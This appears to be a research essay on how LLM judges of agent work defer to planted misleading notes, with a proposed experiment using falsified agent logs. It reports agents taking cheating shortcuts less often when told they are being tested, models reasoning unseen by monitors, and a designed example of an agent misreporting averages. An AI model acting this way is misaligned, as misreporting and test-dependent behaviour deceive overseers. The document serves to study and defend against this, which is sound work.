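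The 40% figure for Opus weights each task set equally, while the table weights each record equally. Results for a single judge and task set ranged from 3% (Sonnet on software bugs) to 77% (Qwen on databases, 36 of 47). Sonnet was also the agent in the software and terminal tasks, so its steadiness there may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

Opus was the most accurate judge without the note, but the note also swayed it the most. An ordinary accuracy test would have ranked Opus first without revealing this weakness.

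### How many verdicts would have changed anyway

Brown and colleagues attribute the changes to the note because they took the majority of three verdicts each time. But they don't report a second set of three verdicts without the note, and judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing else has changed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges comparing pairs of answers changed about 14% of their verdicts on a rerun. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a rate of 6.4% even at the setting that minimises randomness, and *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found 21.2% when the two models being compared were closely matched.

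Taking the majority of three verdicts removes much of this noise if every record is equally unstable. In that case, if a judge is right on 75 of 100 records and any single verdict has a 14% chance of differing on a rerun, a second round of three would overturn only about 2% of the correct majority verdicts.

But the changes tend to come from a few difficult items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one specialised judge changed its verdict only where it had put the probability of a pass close to 50%. Suppose the verdicts on 28 of the 100 records are coin flips and the other 72 never change. A single rerun still changes 14% of verdicts. Of the 75 correct majority verdicts, 14 are now correct only by chance, and about seven of these would be wrong on a rerun, so the harmful flip rate would be about 9% even without a note.

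Brown and colleagues tested two notes. The weaker one, a hesitant remark from someone who claimed no expertise, overturned 8% of correct verdicts, or 11% if each combination of judge and task set counts equally. Noise from repeated judging alone could explain most or all of that. It cannot explain the effect of the confident note, which overturned 26% of correct verdicts in the same comparison, because the noise should have been about the same with either note.

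This problem affects helpful flips even more. In the coin-flip example, about seven of the 25 wrong verdicts would become correct on a second round, a helpful flip rate of 28%. Some of the note's apparent benefit probably comes from giving the judge a second attempt at a difficult record.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had the same difficulty studying models that look for security flaws in code. They considered measuring how often a model changed its verdict, but found that harmless changes to the prompt produced similar rates. They instead compared false notes with true notes about the same lines of code to isolate the effect of the falsehood.

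### Notes that predict failure and notes that predict success

On four of the five task sets, a note predicting failure led to a higher harmful flip rate than one predicting success. The table shows these rates with all four judges combined.

| Task set | Note predicts failure | Note predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal | 28% | 5% |
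| Software bugs | 21% | 36% |

Part of this difference may be reasonable. An agent fails if it misses a single requirement, and a judge that has found nothing wrong can't be sure it looked everywhere. A judge that has already found a fault has a better reason to ignore a note saying there is none. For the software tasks, Brown and colleagues suggest that the records often contained passing tests, which made failure harder to believe and success easier to believe.

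Liu and Gao found the opposite pattern. Their notes came from a program that analyses code, and some were wrong about whether a safety check was present. False assurances that the check was present lowered one DeepSeek model's detection of real flaws to 64%, from 75% with true notes. But false alarms that the check was missing from repaired functions raised the share the model correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because they prompted it to look for the check, which it then found. Seven newer models also moved further towards false assurances than towards false alarms.

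The two experiments may be compatible. Liu and Gao's alarms named a particular operation, so a model could refute them by reading a few lines. The note in Brown's experiment did not specify what the agent had got wrong, so a judge could search indefinitely without ruling out a fault.

### Finding the right answer and then deferring

To learn how the judges went wrong, Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each harmful flip with the same judge's work on the same record without the note. They classified most of the Claude judges' failures as deference, in which the judge reaches the correct conclusion and then overrides it, as in the database example. Deference accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this part used Opus 4.6 or 4.7.)

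Other judges invented support for the note. One confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, then failed the agent anyway, reasoning that the real test probably looked in a different folder.

Judges also sometimes stopped checking too soon. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own tables with 12 rows instead. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables, discovered this and rated the work 25% complete. When a note said the work was finished, the judge never queried the real tables and rated it 95% complete.

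The automatic classification is only moderately reliable. Three people independently classified 97 harmful flips, all from verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, and at least two agreed on every flip. The three models matched this human majority in 74% of cases, but labelling every flip "deference" would have matched it in 73%. The models labelled 26 flips as invention, while the people labelled only nine.

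Combining three models did not help. Opus alone matched the people 77% of the time, while one of the others did no better than guessing among the three categories. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that majority voting does not generally make LLM judges more reliable, though in that study because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

The human labels support the main finding, with deference at 73%, stopping too soon at 18% and invention at 9%. They are also better evidence than the figures for the Claude judges, which include ratings of qualities such as how well an agent reasoned. No automatic check can establish the correct rating for these, so Brown and colleagues could only measure how far a rating moved from the judge's own earlier ones.

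Both the people and the models relied on the judges' written explanations, which may omit some of what influenced the judges. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges without tools favoured answers attributed to experts but almost never mentioned the attribution when explaining their choices. The database judge stated its reason unusually openly.

As far as these labels can be trusted, the note mostly changed how the judges used their evidence, and less often changed how much they gathered.

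### Whether longer investigations made things worse

Brown and colleagues also report that the Claude judges changed their verdicts more often the longer they investigated. The correlation between the number of turns and harmful flips was 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet, but it was negative for GPT-OSS (−0.27) and Qwen (−0.12). The researchers conclude that telling the Claude judges to look harder would not fix the problem.

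The data don't establish that extra checking did harm, because the judges decided for themselves how long to investigate. A difficult record takes more turns and leaves more room for doubt, so difficulty alone could produce the correlation. The note can also prolong an investigation, as when the database judge recounted the rows because the expert's claim contradicted its first count.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly assigning judges a small or large number of turns on the same records. It would be easier to sort the records by how many turns the judge took without the note, which gives a measure of difficulty that the note can't have affected.

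### When deferring is reasonable

An AI judge should sometimes revise its assessment when a competent reviewer disagrees, for much the same reason that a reader may reasonably distrust a surprising result. How much it should revise depends on how good its own evidence is.

Suppose a judge has checked little and is 75% sure that an agent succeeded. An expert who is right 90% of the time says the agent failed. If their errors are independent, the odds of success fall from 3 to 1 in favour to 3 to 1 against, so the judge should change its verdict.

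The database judge had much better evidence. Without the note, it was 99% confident of success. The same expert's disagreement should have reduced that only to about 92%. To justify the judge's 70% confidence in failure, the expert would have to be right about 99.6% of the time. These figures assume the judge's stated confidence was accurate, but the judge had counted all 200 rows and the note contained no evidence against the count.

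The judges changed their verdicts more often when they were wrong, as the helpful flip rates show. They may have detected that their evidence was weaker on those records, although the noise described above would produce the same pattern.

A developer may also want a judge to disregard the earlier review even when the earlier reviewer is better than the judge. If the second review is meant to be an independent check, a judge that copies the first makes the two reviews look like stronger evidence than they are.

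### Remedies

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. The last column of the table estimates the net number of correct verdicts lost per 100 records, assuming that the judge is right on 75 of them without the note and that the note contradicts it every time. (The starting rates differ from Sonnet's overall rates in the first table, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.)

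| Remedy | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Net correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 6.0 |
| One-line warning not to rely on earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 0.8 |
| Written guidance based on the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% | 2.8 |
| Second pass that overturns unsupported failures | 16% | 29% | 4.8 |
| Checklist requiring cited evidence | 16% | 19% | 7.3 |

In this experiment, the warning did more good than harm. Per 100 records, it would prevent about ten harmful flips and between four and five helpful ones. Brown and colleagues emphasise that the warning also removed most of the helpful flips, but the judge had three times as many correct verdicts to lose as wrong ones to fix.

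The warning could make the judge less accurate with real reviews. If the earlier reviewer is right 90% of the time and makes independent errors, then in 100 records the reviewer will correctly contradict the judge about 22 times and wrongly contradict it about seven times. At the same flip rates, the warning would prevent one harmful flip and four helpful ones. It would improve accuracy only if the reviewer was right less than about 68% of the time. Brown and colleagues also wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against other misleading information.

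The checklist's poor result makes sense if the main problem is deference, because a judge that has found the right evidence can cite it and still give the wrong verdict.

Liu and Gao had more success with a separate model call that checked each of the tool's claims against the code and passed a list of the failed claims to the model doing the audit. In a test planned in advance on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the notes were false assurances (p = 0.002). The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant. Their best change to the instructions looked promising at first but failed on new data.

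How a developer words an earlier finding also matters. In a separate test with Sonnet, asking it to check for certain errors had between a third and a half of the effect of saying the errors were present.

### Beliefs that the judge already holds

The note in Brown's experiment supplied an expectation from outside, like the expert forecast that Chopra and colleagues showed to economists. A developer can delete such a note, and an experimenter can attach it to records at random. An expectation that comes from a model's training is harder to study because researchers can't remove it for half the records. They have to identify the expectation first and then give the model evidence that agrees or disagrees with it.

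In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) recorded the probability that three small models assigned to each possible answer before they started to reason. When a model strongly favoured an answer at the start, its reasoning was more likely to end up supporting that answer. This doesn't prove bias by itself, because a confident first answer may be correct.

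Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges more directly in *Judging Against the Reference*. They asked 13 judges to grade answers to factual questions against a supplied answer key, then replaced the correct key with a wrong one. The judges were supposed to follow the key even when they believed it was wrong, but they often rejected answers that matched it. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new key was a random answer of the same general type. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 percentage points.

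Brown's judges gave up their own findings because of a note, but these judges ignored the supplied answer key and kept to their own beliefs. So LLM judges do not trust everything in the prompt. The key also had no confident expert behind it and was often absurd. When the wrong key was plausible, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell only to 77.1%.

Lee and colleagues offer another test as evidence that the judges' beliefs caused the failures. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answers as the new key. The judge graded about equally well with either key. If its beliefs had caused the failures, it should have done worse with the original key, which contradicted them. Perhaps judges hold wrong beliefs less firmly than correct ones. The failures were also larger for well-known people and for facts that never change, which does suggest that strong beliefs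 matter.

Directly instructing GPT-4o to follow the key reduced its loss on science questions only from 48.7 to 34.1 points. The one-line warning in Brown's experiment removed a larger share of the harm. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm comparison, but a model could plausibly set aside a note more easily than something it learned in training.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, wrote logic puzzles with made-up words so that models couldn't rely on knowledge from training and the only belief they could have was their own previous answer. Nearly all the models handled new facts better when those facts supported that answer than when they overturned it. On one type of puzzle, GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the overturning facts as evidence against its answer but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. This resembles the judge that counted 200 rows but still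 failed the agent, except that these models stuck to their own answer instead of deferring to somebody else's.

A simpler explanation for part of that gap may be that models tend to repeat their previous answers. Repeating the previous answer is correct when a new fact supports it, so a model with this tendency would seem biased even if it had no preference for evidence that supports its answer. Extended reasoning almost eliminated the gap for one model, Qwen3-32B, on the same type of puzzle.

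A judge with tools also has to choose which checks to run, and its beliefs may affect that choice. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game from a 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers that follow a hidden rule, guesses the rule and proposes other sets of three to test the guess. If the rule is "increasing numbers" and the player guesses "even numbers", testing 8, 10 and 12 won't reveal the mistake, but testing 3, 5 and 7 will. In all 11 model set-ups, the models proposed more tests that fitted their guess than contradicted it.

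In the six set-ups where the model reasoned at length before answering, prompts that encouraged it to consider opposites raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the other five, one of the two prompts helped slightly and the other lowered the average. Confirming tests only partly explain the failures. Turning on extended reasoning for Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though a smaller share of the tests it proposed could contradict its guess.

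## Designing the same test for AI judges of agents' work

Brown and colleagues gave judges a false expectation but did not change the agents' work, while the planted-error studies added errors to papers but never varied the papers' conclusions. An experimenter has to vary both the evidence and the judge's expectation in the same set of records to learn whether a judge overlooks more bad evidence when it expects the conclusion.

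Suppose a developer wants to stop a small language model from making claims that its source document does not support. The developer asks an AI agent to compare two training methods, one using 2,000 human-checked examples and the other using 2,000 unchecked examples. The agent trains five models with each method, tests all ten and reports which method works better. An LLM judge then reads the record of the agent's work and accepts or rejects the report. Agents already do work like this. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that developed ways to reduce alignment failures in small models, including unsupported claims.

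### Four versions of one record

In every version, the agent reports five-run averages of 73.0% for the winning method and 69.0% for the losing one. The score is the share of test answers that the source supports. In the log, the losing method's runs are always 71, 70, 69, 68 and 67, which average 69.0 as reported. Only the winner's name and run scores change between versions.

| Version | Winner | Winner's runs in the log | True average | Reported average |
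|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, expected | Checked examples | 75, 74, 73, 72, 71 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Falsified, expected | Checked examples | 74, 73, 72, 64, 62 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| Intact, unexpected | Unchecked examples | 75, 74, 73, 72, 71 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| Falsified, unexpected | Unchecked examples | 74, 73, 72, 64, 62 | 69.0 | 73.0 |

In the falsified versions, the agent leaves the winning method's two worst runs out of the average but claims to include all five. With those runs included, the methods tie, so the report's conclusion is wrong. The planted error has to change the conclusion because a judge could reasonably accept a report with a harmless slip.

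A judge can find this error by recalculating one average from the log. In a harder version, the experimenter deletes the logs of the two weak runs, so the evidence is missing. In another, the log lists invented scores of 75, 74, 73, 72 and 71, which are consistent with the claim but higher than the saved models really score. Only a judge that reruns the test can discover this. The experimenter should report results for each version separately, because a judge may do well on one and badly on another.

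### Why the data have to change with the conclusion

If the experimenter changed only the winner's name in the agent's last paragraph, which would be much less work, the log would contradict the report. A judge that rejected the report would then be catching a real error, and the experimenter would wrongly count this as prejudice against an unexpected conclusion.

So the experimenter has to swap the two methods everywhere in the record, including the scores, tables, charts and the agent's messages along the way. Mahoney had to swap only two curves and their data. In an agent's record, the original result can remain in many more places, such as file names, training times or a log line about loading the checked examples. If the judge can rerun the test, the experimenter also has to swap the saved models, but even that doesn't work if the judge can retrain them from scratch.

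One solution is to give the judge too little computing time for retraining. Another is to find settings where each method really does win and use two genuine records. This avoids invented data, but the records will differ in more than their conclusions, the problem of bundled attributes that Boudreau describes in human peer review. With swapped data, "intact" can only mean that everything the judge can check supports the conclusion, not that the experiment came out that way.

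The experimenter should also remove any remarks by the agent that hint at the expected result, such as "as expected, the checked examples win", from all four versions. Brown and colleagues found that their false note had a sizeable effect even when they inserted it midway through the record as one of the agent's messages, though roughly half the effect it had in the judge's instructions. If the records need to stay the same length, neutral filler can replace the remarks, because in the same study a note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length.

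### Asking the judge what it expects

Mahoney had to infer his referees' beliefs from a list of reviewers. With an AI judge, the experimenter can hide the record, describe the task and the two methods, and ask the judge which method will win and with what probability.

The order of the options can affect the judge's answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, and swapping the order changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The experimenter should therefore ask several times in each order and average the answers. If the judge gives the checked examples an 85% chance of winning when they come first and 65% when they come second, its forecast is 75%.

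The forecast is best collected in a separate session, because a judge that has just predicted a winner may stick to that prediction, as models tended to do with their previous answers in Sadhu's logic puzzles. Forecasts are also specific to each judge, so a record may count as expected for one model and unexpected for another.

Comparisons with a forecast near 50% are a useful check. Neither conclusion is unexpected, so swapping the methods should hardly affect the verdict. If the verdict changes much, the judge may favour one method for some other reason, perhaps because checked data sound more responsible. Across the experiment, the expected winner should sometimes be the less careful method and sometimes the more careful one. Otherwise, a preference for the expected winner will be impossible to separate from a preference for the more careful method.

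### Three effects from four acceptance rates

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of intact records (IE) and 80% of falsified ones (FE) when it expects the conclusion, and 85% of intact records (IU) and 45% of falsified ones (FU) when it does not. In the labels for these rates, I and F stand for intact and falsified evidence, and E and U for an expected and an unexpected conclusion.

The evidence effect is the average fall in acceptance when the evidence is falsified:

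½[(IE − FE) + (IU − FU)] = ½[15 + 40] = 27.5 points

The conclusion effect is the average fall when the conclusion becomes unexpected:

½[(IE − IU) + (FE − FU)] = ½[10 + 35] = 22.5 points

The interaction is the difference between the evidence effects for the two conclusions:

(IU − FU) − (IE − FE) = 40 − 15 = 25 points

Falsifying the evidence lowers acceptance by 40 points when the conclusion is unexpected, but by only 15 when it is expected. The difference between these drops, the interaction, bears on whether the judge notices falsified evidence less when it expects the conclusion. An experiment that used only expected conclusions would have found an evidence effect of 15 points, and one that used only intact records would have found a conclusion effect of 10 points, but neither could have revealed the interaction.

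The table shows how other judges might behave. All the rates are invented.

| Judge | IE | FE | IU | FU | Evidence effect | Conclusion effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes by the conclusion alone | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Checks, with no preference | 90 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks, but distrusts surprises | 90 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
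| The judge above | 95 | 80 | 85 | 45 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Rejects most surprises | 90 | 40 | 45 | 35 | 30 | 25 | −40 |

The judge that accepts unexpected results less often may be right to do so, because an unexpected result can indicate faults that the record doesn't show. Falsified evidence still lowers this judge's acceptance rate by the same amount whether the result is expected or not. The last judge's large negative interaction may arise because it rejects so many unexpected conclusions even when the evidence is sound that bad evidence can't lower their acceptance rate much further. The same interaction could also appear if the judge checked expected conclusions more carefully.

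A similar problem affects the interaction of 25 points. Suppose the judge forms an overall impression of each record, accepts those above some threshold, and has impressions that follow a normal curve. A fall from 95% to 80% acceptance then corresponds to an impression 0.80 standard deviations worse. If the judge applies a stricter threshold to unexpected conclusions but gives the planted error the same weight, its acceptance rate for them should fall from 85% to about 59%. That drop is 26 points instead of 15, so a stricter threshold alone would produce an interaction of about 11 points. The other 14 need a different explanation, such as less checking when the judge expects the conclusion. The exact split depends on the assumed curve, but the experimenter needs to know more than the verdicts.

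### Comments, verdicts and what the judge opened

The experimenter should therefore record separately whether the judge mentioned the dropped runs and whether it rejected the report. If the judge mentions them equally often for both conclusions but rejects fewer reports with the expected one, it noticed the error and gave it less weight in those reports. If it mentions them less often when it expects the conclusion, it either missed them or noticed them without mentioning them, an ambiguity that Mahoney and Emerson could not resolve.

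The judge's log can show whether it opened the evidence. Suppose it opened the file of run scores in 90% of records with an unexpected conclusion and 50% of those with an expected one. This would be good evidence that it checked expected conclusions less. If it opened the file equally often for both, the difference in its verdicts must come later, from how it read the scores or what it reported.

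A log can still leave out the important step, because recent models can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in this study, with no written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems of about six minutes. Comparing two averages is far easier, so a judge might notice the dropped runs, decide that they don't matter and record neither step.

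The experiment also needs a scorer to decide whether a comment identifies the planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models, which agreed unanimously on 93.5% of first-round decisions, but they compared the pipeline with a human annotator on only one paper. The models could agree because they share the expectation being tested. In this example, the scorer can simply check whether the comment mentions that the winner's average leaves out two runs. The experimenter can also replace the names of the methods before passing the comment on, so that the scorer can't tell which conclusion the judge saw.

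### Checking the experiment itself

The experimenter needs neutral edits, such as reformatted timestamps and renamed files, that change about as much text as the falsification does. Dycke and Gurevych recommend averaging a reviewer's results over several neutral versions of each paper, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one choice of wording. If neutral edits alone lower acceptance by five points, a 15-point fall after falsification overstates the effect of the falsification.

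The intact versions serve as clean copies for counting false alarms. They may contain accidental mistakes, so someone has to check unexpected complaints before counting them as false alarms.

Every planted error needs proof that the judge could have found it. A person or program with the same files, tools and time limit should be able to demonstrate the error, and should fail to find it in the intact version. Zubeldia and colleagues screened each proposed error with an automatic check and tried again when an error failed it. Errors of fact are easier to validate than errors of emphasis. The researchers who checked Dycke and Gurevych's edits disagreed more often about altered conclusions and findings, partly because some changes were ambiguous, such as inserting the word "significant".

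Measuring noise requires repeated runs. If the experimenter takes the majority of three verdicts on each record, as Brown and colleagues did, a second set of three on the same unaltered records shows how often the majority changes by chance.

A short program can act as a reference judge. It recalculates the averages and rejects any report that gets them wrong, so its acceptance rates in the four versions should be 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%. The analysis should then show an evidence effect of 100 points and no other effect. If it doesn't, there is an error in the records or the scoring. I would also add a deliberately biased program that recalculates only when the conclusion is unexpected. It should accept everything except the falsified, unexpected records, which would produce an interaction of 100 points. This would show that the experiment can detect a bias, much as Dycke and Gurevych used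 an artificial reviewer to show that their measures could detect a good reaction to damage.

### Why the detection rate misleads by itself

One judge flags 70% of falsified records and 40% of intact ones, while another flags 45% of falsified records and 10% of intact ones. The second judge is better at telling the two kinds of record apart, even though it catches fewer of the falsified ones.

The usual measure of how well a judge tells the two kinds of record apart is d-prime:

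d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of intact records that the judge flags, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. The calculation assumes that the judge's suspicion varies as much for intact records as for falsified ones.

| Judge | Falsified records flagged | Intact records flagged | Calculation | d′ |
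|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags freely | 70% | 40% | 0.524 + 0.253 | 0.78 |
| Flags sparingly | 45% | 10% | −0.126 + 1.282 | 1.16 |

The judge that flags fewer records is better at telling falsified records from intact ones. If it lowered its threshold until it also flagged 40% of intact records, it should catch about 82% of the falsified ones.

The judge that flags freely could still be the better one to use as it stands. In 1,000 records of which 100 are falsified, it catches 70 and raises 360 false alarms, while the judge that flags sparingly catches 45 and raises 90. The 25 extra catches come with 270 extra false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing a falsified record is at least 11 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer with severe risks and plenty of staff might accept the extra false alarms.

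The same calculation can show that a judge catches more falsified records behind unexpected conclusions mainly because it has a lower threshold for flagging them. Suppose a judge flags 25% of falsified records when it expects the conclusion and 50% when it doesn't. If its false-positive rates are 5% and 15%, d-prime is 0.97 and 1.04, which is practically no difference. The judge tells good evidence from bad about equally well in both cases, but flags records more readily when it doubts the conclusion. This is still unequal treatment, though the remedy would be a common threshold, because asking the judge to look harder at expected conclusions might not improve its discrimination.

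Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many falsified records there are. AISI had this problem in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* when it used an AI monitor to search agent records for cheating. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, used examples that people had found to estimate how many cases the monitor missed, and treated its counts as lower bounds. People probably find the more obvious cases, so this kind of estimate may be too low. Planted errors avoid this bias because the experimenter chooses how hard they are to see.

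### How many records the experiment needs

The number of records needed to tell two detection rates p₁ and p₂ apart, with an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

for each group. With rates of 25% and 50%, this is 7.84 × 0.4375 ÷ 0.0625, or about 55 falsified records with an expected conclusion and 55 with an unexpected one. Smaller gaps are much more expensive. To tell 25% from 35%, the experimenter would need about 326 records per group.

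Measuring the interaction in acceptance rates takes more records than measuring the evidence or conclusion effect because the interaction combines four uncertain numbers. Detecting the 25-point interaction above would take about 74 records in each of the four versions, or nearly 300 in all. With 100 records per version, the margin of error would be 15 points either way for the interaction, compared with 7.5 points for the evidence and conclusion effects.

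These figures assume independent records, and an experiment can easily have fewer of those than it seems to. If each record gives m results with a correlation of ρ between them, the experimenter needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many results. Ten planted errors per record with a correlation of 0.2 would raise the requirement from 55 errors to 154. For this reason, Zubeldia and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole papers. They also spread each paper's 12 errors over three copies, since a paper with 12 new errors would look little like an ordinary one.

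Repeated runs help even less. If five runs on the same record correlate at 0.8, they provide about as much information as 1.2 independent records. They measure how consistent the judge is on that record but can't replace a wider range of records.

The test needs fewer comparisons if it uses all four versions of each one, each in a separate session, because difficult comparisons are then equally common in every group.

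### One judge used many times

Emerson's trial had 210 reviewers and one paper in two versions, so we learned about reviewers in general, but only from their response to that paper. By contrast, the result of an experiment with one AI judge and 55 comparisons may hold for many records, but only for that model with those instructions and tools. A developer who changes any of these has to run the experiment again.

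Using one judge everywhere also makes its biases more damaging. When a journal sends papers to different people, one reviewer's expectations may offset another's, but when a company sends every agent record to the same model, the same biases affect every record. Running the model three times doesn't help much. Litvak found that extra runs of one model uncovered no additional planted errors.

The judge may also share those expectations with the agent. Two models trained on the same papers will probably both expect checked examples to win. The agent may then stop looking for mistakes once its result matches that expectation, and the judge may be lenient about the same result. The experiment should include agents from several developers, because with records from only one agent, researchers can't distinguish a general bias from a judge's preference for work like its own. It should also vary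 which model plants the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues used a Claude model for one field and a Gemini model for the other.

A judge may also have seen the answer in its training data. Brown and colleagues suspect that this affected their software tasks, which come from a widely used public benchmark. A judge that has memorized the correct solution doesn't need to check the agent's evidence. New comparisons with unpublished results are safer, for the same reason that Zubeldia and colleagues chose papers newer than their models' training data.

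### Long records

Human reviewers have the whole paper, but an AI judge may not be able to take in the whole record of an agent's work. A record of ten training runs may fill hundreds of pages, most of it routine output. When papers were too long for a model to use reliably, Dycke and Gurevych truncated them to a length it could handle. If an agent's record is truncated this way, the two weak runs may be cut, and the experiment will count the missing text as a failure of judgement.

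The experimenter should confirm that the relevant lines reach the judge and put them in the same place in all four versions. Repeating the comparison with the lines at the beginning, middle and end would show whether position matters. Short extracts containing only the ten scores and the final report would also be useful. A judge that catches the dropped runs in the extract but not in the full record can check an average but needs help finding the scores.

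### Judges that suspect a test

The reviewers in Emerson's trial knew that a fake paper might arrive during the year but had no particular reason to suspect the one they received. AI models suspect tests far more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that oversight depends on are weakening. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

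*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes between considering the possibility of being tested and acting on it. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's own audit of the model, a judge concluded from readings of the model's internal state that a belief about being tested had shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication of the size or direction of these changes.

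An experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, shows how to measure whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls tentative, tested agents doing a task, so we don't know whether judges respond the same way.

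An experimenter could add a similar line for half the records in each of the four versions. If the judge catches many more dropped runs with the line, its results without it may also be better than its everyday work, because it may have behaved as if it were being tested anyway.

If the judge suspected a test equally in all four versions, it would look more careful overall, but this would not obviously create an interaction. Its suspicion may be unequal, though, because a record with a surprising winner and two missing runs looks more like a trap than one with an ordinary result. A judge that spotted the trap and checked harder would then appear biased towards expected conclusions. To measure this suspicion, the experimenter can ask the same model in separate sessions how likely each version is to be a test. Mixing a few altered records into a large stream of genuine ones should also help,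 since a judge that finds errors in half the records will soon have reason to suspect a test.

### Research with no agreed answer

Whether two runs are missing from an average is a matter of fact. Other questions about the agent's comparison call for judgment, such as whether the test was fair or whether the result deserves a follow-up, and experts may disagree about them even after reading everything.

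Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 model-written research proposals, with four researchers scoring each. At first, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement was 68% among the preferences they then held with strong confidence.

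For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a scale from 1 to 5. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested in August 2026, agreed with 60% of them, and none of the other models was clearly better than chance.

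I would not conclude from this that the models have poor judgement in general. A reader commenting on the *TASTE* post objects that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models had little opportunity to investigate. The ten-minute figure matches the published schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. Small differences between models also mean little, because there were only 92 pairs and many of them share a proposal.

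The reasons for the disagreements matter more for judging agents. According to a model's classification of the recorded discussions, 17% arose because a researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix, and 23% arose from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. The experts' preferences therefore partly reflected what they expected to happen. A judge that learns to match those preferences may learn the expectations too, and would then score well for the habit that the four-version design is meant to detect.

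Giving the judge examples of expert preferences could make this worse. When Baig and colleagues tried it, the models often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

An experimenter should therefore base the main result on errors of fact and report disputed flaws separately. Several experts could first assess each disputed flaw with the winner's name hidden, discuss it and state their confidence. Keeping only the flaws they agree on gives a cleaner test but leaves out the difficult cases where a judge's expectations can most influence its verdict.

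### Grading the evidence before the conclusion is shown

Some journals have reviewers assess a study before they know its results. A developer can go further with an AI judge of agents' work by showing it the results while hiding which method they favour.

The judge first receives the task, the code and the logs, with the methods renamed X and Y and the agent's final report removed. It recalculates the averages, decides whether X or Y won and grades the evidence. The developer saves this grade, then reveals the names and the report and asks for a verdict. Suppose the judge grades the evidence as sound and finds that Y won, but rejects a report with the same conclusion after being told that Y stands for the unchecked examples. The developer can see that the names or the report changed the judge's assessment, and can ask for a reason.

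This should help most with judges that find the right answer and then override it, the most common failure in Brown's experiment, because the saved grade preserves what the judge found. It should also help if expectations reduce checking, since a judge that can't identify which method is X has less reason to skip checks.

Hiding something from a model may work better than telling the model to ignore it. *TASTE* told models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, how well they answered it still seemed to drive 42% of the models' explanations. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues removed the question, but they had only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three pairs.

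Brown and colleagues came close to testing evidence-first grading with a checklist. It made the judge work out the requirements itself, cite a specific observation for each one, and pass the agent only if the judge had verified them all. The checklist prevented few harmful flips, though the judge could see the misleading note throughout. The result shows that demanding evidence is not enough, but not whether withholding the conclusion until the judge has committed to a verdict would help.

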